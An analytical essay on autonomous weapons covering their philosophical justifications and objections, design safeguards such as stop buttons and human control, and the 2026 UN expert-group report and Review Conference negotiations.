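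Each operation also needs a named authoriser who is free to refuse, and operators should be able to record an objection that their superiors cannot delete. An authorisation should lapse when the commander changes, because the new commander has not accepted it.

The weapon should come with a short list of its known failures in plain words, such as "mistakes tractors for guns at dusk", signed by the developers and updated after every investigation. The developers are then responsible for any failures they left out, and the commander is responsible for ignoring any on the list. If the planned area or hour matches an item on the list, the software should hold the launch until the commander changes the plan or gives a reason for going ahead.

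A stop button needs testing as much as the warhead does. If trials show that a stop order can take up to 90 seconds to take effect, the screen should count down to the last moment at which stopping will still work. If jamming blocks one order in five, the commander should plan on the stop failing at least that often. Any operator should be able to use the button without asking permission, and the army should not punish an operator who stops an attack in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

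## Whether a machine may kill, even accurately

Stop buttons, logs and limits all deal with a weapon's mistakes. Suppose a weapon that hunts the men shelling the port kills the wrong person once in 1,000 attacks, while soldiers would do so five times. It recognises surrender as well as soldiers do, and a commander answers for every launch. Is anything still wrong with letting it choose whom to kill?

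If the case against autonomous weapons rests only on their technical flaws, it will weaken as the engineering improves. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser complained that most earlier objections were about such flaws, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) explains. They wanted to know whether any objection would still apply to a weapon that worked.

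### The lives-saved argument

The best-known case for such weapons comes from Ronald Arkin, the roboticist behind the ethical governor. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Armies must spare civilians where they can do so without giving up a justified aim.
2. Machines feel no fear, rage or fatigue, and do not need to protect themselves.
3. With good enough sensors and software, they will therefore kill fewer civilians than soldiers would.
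4. Nothing else about using them is wrong enough to outweigh the lives saved.
5. Once they reach that standard, armies may use them, and perhaps must.

A frightened soldier who thinks a man is reaching for a rifle may shoot first, but a robot can wait, because waiting risks only the robot. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) adds that robots could combine information from many sensors faster than people can. Robots working beside soldiers could also report crimes, and soldiers who knew this might commit fewer.

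Much of his evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Angry troops were about twice as likely as calm ones to behave unethically.

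In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin doesn't expect machines to behave perfectly or to be ready soon. He supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards, and would then use them only in narrow situations alongside soldiers. But he thinks a ban would be premature. Human Rights Watch had called using precision-guided bombs in cities a moral imperative, and Arkin asks why the same reasoning would not apply to a robot that spared more civilians.

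Strawser's 2010 principle of unnecessary risk holds that commanders should not expose their own soldiers to lethal danger if a safer method would achieve the same good aim without injustice. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that the principle also justifies spears, guns, tanks and planes, provided the war is just. Strawser applied the principle to remotely piloted drones. It applies less to removing the pilot's role, because the pilot is already out of danger. In UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, Strawser said that a strike needs a morally responsible human agent.

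### Which humans to compare it with

The Iraq survey shows that many soldiers behave badly, but it does not measure how often they kill the wrong person. A flying munition cannot commit the crime of kicking a prisoner, but that is not a reason to use one. Showing that machines would save lives requires comparing the rate of wrongful deaths caused by soldiers with the rate caused by machines doing the same job.

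The weapon must also be compared with the right humans. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* sets the standard at better than the average soldier. But suppose that in 1,000 attacks infantry would mistakenly kill five people, the autonomous weapon two, and a remote crew with the same sensors and ten minutes to think only one. The weapon meets the standard but is still the wrong choice. The remote crew is also out of danger, so much of the advantage Arkin sees in machines that feel no fear does not depend on autonomy. Autonomy helps most where a radio link will fail or a crew would be too slow, tired or bored.

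Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), rejects comparing such weapons with soldiers. He argues that an officer who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't defend this by pointing out that other units kill three. Soldiers have the power and freedom to obey the law, so it is reasonable to expect them to obey it perfectly, even though they often don't. Sparrow concludes that sending a machine that will predictably break the rules is defensible only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

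This is right about deliberate killing, but the weapon in question kills civilians only by mistake. A commander who doesn't believe that only numbers matter should still care which of two lawful methods is more likely to kill the farmer by mistake. Sparrow is more convincing about consent. Some civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas reportedly preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, but they were choosing between two threats to their lives, so their preference does not amount to consent to either.

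An AI-enabled weapon feels no rage, but a commander who does can choose its targets. Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, punishment and ethnic hatred, and says that such thinking is alien to AI. Some soldiers would refuse to attack targets chosen for these reasons, but a weapon would attack them unless its software contained a prohibition that the commander couldn't remove.

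### More strikes, shared faults and the evidence so far

A lower error rate saves lives only if the number of attacks does not rise too much. If soldiers would make 100 attacks and kill the wrong person in 5 per cent of them, they would make five such mistakes. A weapon with a 2 per cent error rate would make six if its army used it 300 times. In general, total mistakes fall only when

(attacks with the machine / attacks without it) < (human error rate / machine error rate)

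Here the gain would disappear once the army made 2.5 times as many attacks. More attacks aren't always bad, since they might shorten the war. But if strikes are cheap and safe for its own troops, an army has a reason to order more of them, and Sparrow thinks governments would also start wars more readily.

Another worry is that every copy of a weapon has the same faults. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each meet a farmer burning stubble, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking the fire for a gun. About ten farmers die. If 1,000 copies of one model meet the same farmers, there might instead be a 1 per cent chance that they all make the mistake and a 99 per cent chance that none does. The expected number of deaths is ten either way, but the army can learn from the soldiers' early mistakes, whereas the copies might kill all 1,000 farmers in one night.

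Soldiers share faults too, since a rumour or a bad order can spread through a whole division. Engineers can also repair every copy of a model at once, which nobody can do with soldiers. Shared faults are therefore more a reason to launch a few weapons at a time and examine the results than a reason never to use them.

Public evidence that machines err less than humans is still thin in 2026. Human analysts did better than Maven in the older figures, and the simulated drone in the REBAR tests recognised civilians well but often marked targets close to them. A founder of Foundation, a company testing robot soldiers in Ukraine, claims "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* The claim may be about saving soldiers, and without error rates it is not evidence that the robots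 would spare civilians.

The claim that machines will err less than people is plausible for military targets that look unlike anything civilian, but unproven for people in a town. Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, accepted in 2016 that existing systems could reliably tell military from civilian objects in some settings, such as combat against submarines, aircraft, tanks and mobile artillery. He thought autonomous weapons might outperform people there, though they would still struggle to recognise a crippled ship or a crew that had given up.

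### The dignity argument

The philosopher Peter Asaro and the late human rights lawyer Christof Heyns object to letting machines decide to kill, even if the machines are accurate. Asaro argues that morality, dignity, justice and law forbid "an automated system making the decision to take a human life". He says that killing someone with respect for their dignity requires recognising them as a human being and judging that there is enough reason to end their life, and that a machine can do neither. Heyns, who called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons as a United Nations investigator in 2013, held that such a weapon reduces people to objects, because it processes them as data and they cannot appeal to its humanity.

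The philosopher Leonard Kahn (not the Kahn of the West Point experiment) helps to explain the intuition with an example in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022). He imagines a university that has bought a derelict building full of diseased vermin. Few people would object to sending in a robot to kill the vermin, but many would object to a robot that hunted human beings, even if it never chose the wrong ones, because it seems to treat people like vermin.

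Kahn takes this objection seriously but denies that it justifies a complete ban. He imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. The only soldiers available will probably attack civilians, while an advanced autonomous weapon would reliably spare them. Kahn thinks dignity permits the officer to use the weapon, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale abuses of civilians. He says the weapon should replace even well-behaved soldiers if it distinguishes civilians better than they do and nothing else counts against it.

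Kahn reasons that some violations of dignity are worse than others. Failing to protect civilians destroys their ability to live their own lives, whereas contempt for enemy fighters is bad but does not take that ability away from them. He gives near-absolute priority to preventing the more serious kind.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks dignity always outweighs lives. But it assumes that contempt is the lesser wrong, and a defender of Asaro would say that killing a man like vermin is among the most serious wrongs one can do to him. The priority rule is also too strong if it lets a tiny improvement in accuracy justify any amount of contempt. And the officer with the undisciplined soldiers may be able to wait for better ones.

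### Killing for the right reasons

Another objection, from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, is that an autonomous weapon may select the right target but can't do so for the reasons that make the killing right. They first describe a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain race. He follows every order and kills only lawful targets, but most people would still think it wrong to send him, because he kills for the wrong reasons. They then describe a sociopath who obeys the same rules but cannot see why a human life matters. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath, so an army that adopted such weapons would be choosing, as a policy, to let killers of this kind fight its wars.

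They think this is a strong reason against letting the weapons make life-and-death decisions, but it does not rule the weapons out in every case. The reason might be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer moral and practical mistakes than soldiers, though it would still count against them.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal. A weapon that cannot act for a bad reason may be preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones. On this view, soldiers' motives could make them preferable to the machine only if the whole army were ideal. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* also disputes the argument against deploying the weapons.

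The reply answers the comparison with the racist soldier, because the machine lacks the soldier's hatred. It answers the comparison with the sociopath less well, because having no bad reasons is not the same as having good ones. But a bullet has no reasons either, so whether the weapon's lack of reasons matters depends on whether it really chooses or only carries out the commander's choice.

### Artillery and missiles

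The strongest reply to the dignity argument is that if respecting dignity requires someone to look at each victim and recognise their humanity, most of modern warfare already violates it. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually does not know who is there, a gunner shelling a ridge never sees the men behind it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a response also titled *Robots and Respect*, conclude that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory".

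Sparrow takes the reply seriously before trying to answer it. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that, even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at them as a person. One may attack a gunner because he is firing at the port, but may not torture his child to make him stop. If a robot is the attacker, nobody stands in this relation to the gunner, but if the robot is a tool, the officer who launches it does, just as with a missile. The Blog of the APA post supports seeing the robot as a tool, since it says that people will give near-future robots their goals.

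There are at least four answers to the comparison with artillery.

- **The old weapons may be wrong too.** Many people are uneasy about landmines and anonymous long-range killing, so the comparison could count against those weapons. But few critics of autonomous weapons want to ban all artillery.
- **The weapon is more than a tool.** Sparrow observes that the more its supporters praise its ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that it merely transmits the commander's intention. This is a problem for anyone who advertises the weapon's judgment while denying that it judges.
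- **The means can be disrespectful in itself.** The missile from an autonomous drone kills in the same way as one from a helicopter. Sparrow replies that the officer's means of killing is the whole autonomous system, so the fact that the explosion is the same does not settle whether the means is acceptable.
- **Fighters have not agreed to it.** Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), suggest that people who join an army give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth. A commander cannot pass this permission on to a machine.

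An agreement between fighters would explain why a machine's choice differs from a shell's path. But conscripts agree to very little, and it is unclear why a volunteer who accepts the risk of shelling would not accept a more discriminating weapon. Many would presumably prefer a weapon that could recognise a surrender.

The comparison with an artillery shell is most convincing when a person has already decided what the weapon may attack. A munition that looks for a firing gun in one valley kills the crew because the gun is firing, which is the reason the commander had in mind. It differs from a shell mainly in finding the gun by itself. A weapon that searches a town for people who behave like fighters differs more, because it sorts them by their appearance and movements, and the commander may not know why it chose one man over his neighbour.

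Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept a similar mix of reasons for and against a landmine that could tell soldiers from children. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. It would still improve on an ordinary mine by sparing the children.

### Revulsion and respect

Sparrow's own answer relies on convention. What counts as mutilating a corpse varies between societies, but an army that does what its enemy's society regards as mutilation shows real contempt. In the same way, he argues, if most people are revolted by the idea of a robot killing a person, using one expresses disrespect for the people it kills. He admits the feeling may fade, but thinks it is strong enough for now to justify a treaty against these weapons.

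In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* (2022), Richard Dean accepts the form of this argument but doubts its strength. He first rejects the view that a convention deserves respect only if it rests on sound moral reasoning. Suppose an enemy believes that copper contaminates the soul and asks not to be shot with copper bullets. If other bullets work as well, the army has some reason to use them, even if the belief is a superstition. A demand to face only white soldiers would deserve no such respect, because it is racist.

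But the reason is weak. If copper bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering, the army may use them. A rescuer may use both hands to pull a stranger from a burning car, even where touching her with the left hand is rude. Dean separates this symbolic respect from a deeper respect for persons, which many philosophers regard as the basis of morality. Saving lives usually serves the deeper kind, so it usually takes priority over symbolic respect.

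That seems right about copper, but the ban on mutilating corpses is harder to override. Most people would condemn an army that mutilated the dead to frighten the enemy into surrendering, even if it saved some lives. Sparrow could say that the case of robots is more like that of corpses than copper, but opinion about robots is recent and divided, unlike the old and almost universal rules about the dead. Dean's argument also implies that if an autonomous weapon saves no more lives than the alternatives, even a weak reason is enough for an army not to use it.

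### Mercy

The law permits soldiers to shoot enemy fighters but does not require them to take every shot. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not fire, partly because someone holding up his trousers seemed to him like another human being rather than a fascist.

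Such restraint may be common. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 per cent of the American soldiers interviewed in one Second World War study had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians dispute Marshall's figures, and soldiers may hold fire out of fear as well as mercy. But if human reluctance to fire saves even a few lives, the lives-saved argument does not count them.

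Suppose soldiers would decline 5 per cent of lawful shots and the weapon would decline none. In 1,000 encounters with lawful targets, the weapon would kill 50 fighters whom soldiers would have spared. At the error rates in the opening example, it would save only four people from mistaken attack per 1,000 attacks. Some of the 50 might go on to kill others, so soldiers are not necessarily better. But a fair comparison has to count enemy fighters, whose lives also matter.

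People disagree about whether emotion in war does more good or harm. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2019) asks whether dehumanising war would be bad if it reduced cruelty. *Toward a humanized technology* (2026) argues, drawing on the work of the psychologist Erich Fromm, that removing emotion from killing also removes the moral shock that restrains it, so that violence comes to seem reasonable. Both effects are possible, since a soldier who feels pity for a half-dressed man may feel rage the next day when a friend dies.

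A machine can't pity anyone, but its designers can give it rules that have some of the same effects as pity. Because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can warn a gun crew and give them a minute to leave, or damage the gun and let them run. It can also hold fire on people who are asleep, washing or retreating unless the commander has given a specific reason to attack them. Such rules can save a man's life, but they aren't mercy, because nobody has looked at him and decided to let him live.

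Rules will miss cases that nobody thought of. Probably no programmer would have written a rule to spare a soldier who was running while holding up his trousers, as George Orwell did in the Spanish Civil War. Mercy is possible only if a person sees the target for long enough to respond to them and is free to refuse to fire. The army must not count declining a lawful shot as a failure, or operators will learn to take such shots.

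### The Martens clause and public opinion

The Martens clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, gives moral unease a place in the law of war. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause's modern version in Additional Protocol I keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

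Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. On the strongest reading, a weapon that offends humanity or the public conscience is unlawful even if no treaty bans it. Human Rights Watch has argued that fully autonomous weapons offend both. A more modest reading uses the clause to interpret unclear rules, and the narrowest treats it as a reminder that customary law still applies where treaties don't cover an issue. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice affirmed the clause's importance but did not find the weapons unlawful in all circumstances. It is therefore doubtful that the clause alone could ban autonomous weapons.

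If public conscience matters, opinion polls are some evidence of it. Dean examines two.

| Poll | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | About 1,000 Americans | Robots that choose targets and fire by themselves, "without humans in the loop" | 39% strongly opposed, 16% somewhat opposed |
| Ipsos, published 2021 | Roughly 19,000 adults in 28 countries | Use in war of lethal weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | 41.9% strongly opposed, 19.4% somewhat opposed |

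The American pollsters did not ask for reasons, so the 55 per cent who objected may have been pacifists or have doubted the technology. In the Ipsos poll, 66.2 per cent of opponents, or about 41 per cent of everyone asked, agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Dean calls this weak evidence of widespread revulsion, which is fair, since a person can think that something crosses a moral line without being revolted by it.

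Neither question told people to assume that the machine would kill fewer civilians, so the answers don't show what they would think of an accurate weapon. Both polls were also taken before the 2026 Iran war, which may have changed opinion in either direction. Opinion also depends on the circumstances described. In an American survey experiment published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that people became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect American troops.

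Evidence about officers is scarcer. The American officers in Lushenko's survey and the Israeli personnel in the targeting experiment showed some wariness about AI in lethal decisions, but an officer may distrust today's weapon and still see nothing morally wrong with a reliable one.

### Missiles, vehicles and people

The two sides disagree less about particular weapons than about principles. Some of the verdicts below are inferences from their arguments.

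| | Incoming missiles | Guns, tanks and other crewed vehicles | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin | Yes | Yes, in narrow settings, once they outperform soldiers | The same standard, which is much harder to meet |
| Kahn | Yes | Yes, if they spare civilians well enough, and sometimes required | The same |
| Purves, Jenkins and Strawser | Yes | Only if the benefits outweigh the lack of right reasons | The same, with more to outweigh |
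| Sparrow | Yes | Perhaps accurate enough, but a treaty should ban them | No |
| Asaro and Heyns | Yes, if nobody is aboard | No, if the machine decides that the crew will die | No |

Nearly everyone can accept a gun that shoots down missiles, because destroying a missile violates no one's dignity and waiting for a person to decide could mean losing the ship. Sparrow does not count the Phalanx, one such gun, as autonomous in his sense, since its users can predict what it will attack.

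The two sides disagree about crewed vehicles, because destroying a tank usually kills the people inside. But the comparison with artillery and the evidence of accuracy are both strongest for these vehicles. If the commander has chosen the kind of vehicle and the place, and the weapon will attack only guns that are firing, a real reduction in civilian deaths seems enough to outweigh the remaining moral objection.

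The evidence is poorest and the objections are strongest for weapons that select individual people as targets. Some states want a treaty to prohibit these weapons. American policy does not prohibit them but calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, Bain (2026) interprets this standard as resting on traditional military ethics.

A designer can respect most of these views by making equipment the target wherever possible. The munition sent against the guns should recognise guns but not gunners, and should strike when the crew has stepped away if the port can withstand the delay. It should have no mode for pursuing the crew once the gun is destroyed. If an army wants to attack the men themselves, the system should show them to a person who can still decide to let them go.

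## Speed, competition and the rules states have agreed

A designer can build a munition that waits for a gun's crew to step away before attacking the gun. A general who expects the enemy's weapons to fire within seconds may not want a munition that waits. Feldman and colleagues argued in 2019 that competition for speed will gradually remove people from combat decisions unless states prevent this by treaty.

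### Why speed might push people out

Feldman and colleagues start from a model by the American strategist John Boyd, in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A side that gets through this loop faster acts while its opponent is still working out what has happened. They compare this to unarmed combat, in which fighters first circle and assess each other and have time to think. Once they exchange blows, a fighter who stops to think gets hit, so good fighters train their reflexes beforehand.

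Human approval takes up a larger share of the time needed for a strike as the other steps get faster. Suppose a person needs 20 seconds to approve a strike on a gun. If finding the gun and aiming take ten minutes, approval accounts for about 3 per cent of the total time. If software cuts those steps to ten seconds, approval accounts for two-thirds.

Success then breeds trust, and Feldman and colleagues think that once people hand over any control, one should generally assume they have handed over all of it. Rivals are under the same pressure, and because they develop their weapons in secret, neither side can count on the other's restraint. The paper therefore predicts that people will move through four roles:

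1. They decide on each attack, with the machine's help.
2. They supervise a system that fights by itself, and improve it between battles through simulations.
3. They choose in advance where and when the system may act, then activate it.
4. They examine its records once the fighting is over.

At the port, an officer would at first approve each shot at the enemy's guns, but years later the officer's successor might do no more than read the log after a ceasefire.

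Feldman and colleagues require three things of any such system, however advanced. **Interactivity** means users can adjust the system's behaviour and confirm that the change worked. **Transparency** means the system can show which sources it learned a behaviour from, even if it can never really explain itself. **Resiliency** means the system copes with overload, recovers quickly, indicates when its confidence is low and does not freeze.

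Interactivity can conflict with testing because earlier results may not apply once the crew has adjusted the recogniser. The crew should be free to make changes that only restrict what the weapon can attack, but any change that lets it attack more should go back to the engineers.

Feldman and colleagues would keep autonomous weapons out of service until they outperform teams of people and machines, including in making ethically acceptable choices. This is a stricter standard than outperforming the average soldier. They think it would be foolish not to research these weapons while others do, but suspect that regulation and prohibition are a better answer. They compare AI weapons to chemical and biological ones, for which "the only winning move is not to play".

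### Duels and planned strikes

Speed decides some engagements. Suppose two sides each have guns, and radar that can trace shells back to the other side's guns. The side that fires first may destroy the other before it can fire. If both sides keep a 20-second human check before firing, neither gains an advantage. If only one side drops the check, it wins most of the duels. If both drop it, they are level again, but both make more mistakes. Each side does better by dropping the check, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both keep it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty is one way out of it.

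The treaty would work only if each side could tell whether the other was obeying it. That is difficult because the human check may be a software setting, as it is on the Patriot, and a launcher looks the same whether that check is on or off. States are also unwilling to open their software to inspection. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey insisted that nothing in the expert group's report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

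Most planned strikes don't depend on firing before the enemy does. An army that takes half an hour to check an ammunition store loses little, even if the enemy checks nothing, and the building at Minab would still have been there the next morning. The argument from speed therefore doesn't justify rushing the decisions where a careful check is most useful.

Where speed does matter, people can still have control if they set limits beforehand. Feldman and colleagues treat setting limits as a late stage in the decline of the human role, but they also describe how officers and sailors prepare packages of automatic behaviour for Aegis ships, a process they call "human-intensive". Such limits give people control only while they are narrow and somebody has recently reviewed them. A system that stays on for years, with limits nobody remembers setting, is much closer to the decline the paper describes.

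Feldman and colleagues also worry that if two automatic systems faced each other in a crisis and one side switched its system off, the other side's system might classify the shutdown as weakness and attack. A designer can reduce the danger by making the system switch off on a schedule unless somebody renews the order, and by varying the schedule so that the enemy can't exploit the gaps. A shutdown would then be routine and reveal little about the army's intentions.

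### The forecast and the wars of 2026

The paper gave no dates for its predictions, so the wars of 2026 cannot refute it, but they support some parts more than others. Its prediction about trust looks good. Staff at US Central Command reportedly relied too much on Maven's recommendations, and Israeli officers described approving names in about 20 seconds. Both groups still formally made the decisions, but their judgment contributed less and less to them.

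People have mostly stayed in the loop, despite the prediction that they would leave it altogether. A typical drone strike in Ukraine still takes several people, and nearly all autonomous weapons in service have a supervisor. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cited activists who said that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely used. Activists have reason to stress the danger, so their caution carries some weight. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of such weapons on the battlefield.

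The reasons for automating also differ somewhat from those in the paper. Drone makers want autonomy largely because jamming cuts the link to the pilot, a problem that faster human thinking would not solve. At headquarters, the pressure to automate comes from the number of targets. Better radio links would help with the first problem and a shorter target list with the second, so calling automation "inevitable" seems too strong.

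### American policy and company limits

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase sets no minimum time, number of people or amount of information. Its supporters see this as a strength because a ship under missile attack and a team watching a house need different arrangements. But under the pressure Feldman and colleagues describe, the level of judgment considered "appropriate" can fall a little every year without anyone breaking the rule.

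The directive's firmer requirements concern procedure, such as approval by senior officials. Even so, the deputy defence secretary may waive the senior review, though not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The executive can also rewrite the directive, because it is department policy and not a statute. In June 2026 the president ordered it revised within 90 days. The purpose of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command is to use these weapons. Its officers could learn there what the weapons do badly, or the command could press for buying more of them.

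Companies can set limits too. In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that designation in court.

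The Pentagon's concern was reasonable. An elected government, unlike a company, answers for the use of force, and an army cannot depend on a supplier that might withdraw its product during a war. But a supplier knows things about its product that the buyer doesn't. Few people would object if a manufacturer refused to certify a shell for temperatures at which it might explode in the barrel, and Amodei made the same kind of argument about reliability.

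A company's limit gives civilians weak protection because it binds only that supplier, and the army can go to another. An objection based on reliability also no longer holds once the models improve. The company's refusal concerned weapons that fire without a person, but the Pentagon was already using Claude in Maven, where people formally approve each target.

### What the expert group agreed

International rules have come mainly from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted a report on 4 September 2026. Drafts had circulated on 7 July and 3 September, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

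The definition depends on what a weapon can do, and the hard part was separating autonomous weapons from guided missiles. In the United Nations transcript, the chair draws almost the same line as the American directive, which may have made the definition easier for the United States to accept. The definition covers a munition that looks for any gun in the valley, but not a missile sent against four guns that the staff at the port have located.

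According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law of war requires. Anticipating effects and limiting them are separate requirements. A commander may correctly anticipate that a munition will hit every large vehicle in a town but be unable to limit the harm. A small warhead may limit the harm from each strike even though nobody can anticipate what it will hit.

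The adopted report seems to retain the principle. A week later, the chair presented the report at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. He described a requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. France's delegate said the report contained clear prohibitions.

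The wording on human control changed more visibly. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The September text has "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer applies to "control". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy understood this control to be direct or indirect. Turkey stated that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On these readings, limits set before launch can satisfy the rule, as they can under some of the philosophical accounts of control.

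The chair said the report also specifies how people exercise control and lists measures to support that control, reduce risk over a weapon's life and keep people accountable. Delegates disagreed about how much had been lost. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down". The United States called the report's paragraphs on control and human judgment critical advances.

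France welcomed the report and gave the most useful list of what was missing: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, technical standards for testing, and ways to put accountability into practice. These gaps are most serious for recognition systems that change with every update and for munitions that could widen their own search area when jammed.

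The report is not binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in several paragraphs reflects only obligations each state already has.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report went to the Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. According to a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

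*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the proposal. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed alternatives to all the operative words. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though nobody seemed to know what that was. It became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption.

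At about two on Saturday morning, the proposed text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it will be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted new law, who said the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

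Russia and the United States took somewhat different positions at the September meeting covered by the United Nations transcript. Russia said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussions. The United States wanted several more years of detailed work on how existing law applies, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In November it favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST. Israel also opposed binding rules. China committed itself to very little, saying that it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

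European states were divided over how hard to push for a treaty. Austria, Belgium and Ireland helped lead the call for a protocol. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept one that also had non-binding parts. France said the next mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. Britain asked for a mandate that built on the September report, and did not call for a treaty.

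Treaty supporters must now decide whether to leave the convention's process. A treaty negotiated elsewhere, like the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, could be stronger because no single state could block it. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving them, as did India and South Korea. A treaty without the main military powers would do little about the prisoner's dilemma, since the rivals who most fear each other would be outside it. It could still bind countries that make components or buy finished weapons, and it would give everyone else a standard to cite.

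### The Red Cross's two additions

The ICRC called the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiations but wanted two more rules in any treaty.

One rule proposed by the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that people set off by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of breaking the law, because it could attack civilians or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may use force only as a last resort, and a weapon that attacks whoever fits a profile would probably not meet that standard. Moral objections to letting machines target people also support the ban, but the ICRC's case does not depend on them.

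The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Unlike a tank, a bus can change from military to civilian use within a day, taking troops to the front in the morning and passengers home in the evening. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but the group had removed it by July.

The rules would have military disadvantages. Many armed groups fight from pickup trucks, which are not military by nature, so they could escape autonomous attack by not using tanks. Soldiers facing an infantry assault at night with their radios jammed would also lose autonomous weapons as a possible defence. These objections have some force, but recognition is least dependable for pickups and people on foot. An army could still attack them with weapons that a person directs.

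Both rules would also be easier to verify in a treaty than a requirement for human approval, because investigators can often establish what a weapon hit, but outsiders cannot easily find out whether an officer approved the strike. A pattern of autonomous strikes on people or pickups would be evidence that a state was breaking the rules.

A weapon could break the rule on targeting people even if its designers didn't intend it to. If every gun in the training images had a crew around it, the recogniser may have learned to identify guns partly by their crews. Engineers should test the recogniser on guns without people and on people without guns, and reject it if a group of men carrying pipes raises its score for a gun.

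### Whether existing law is enough

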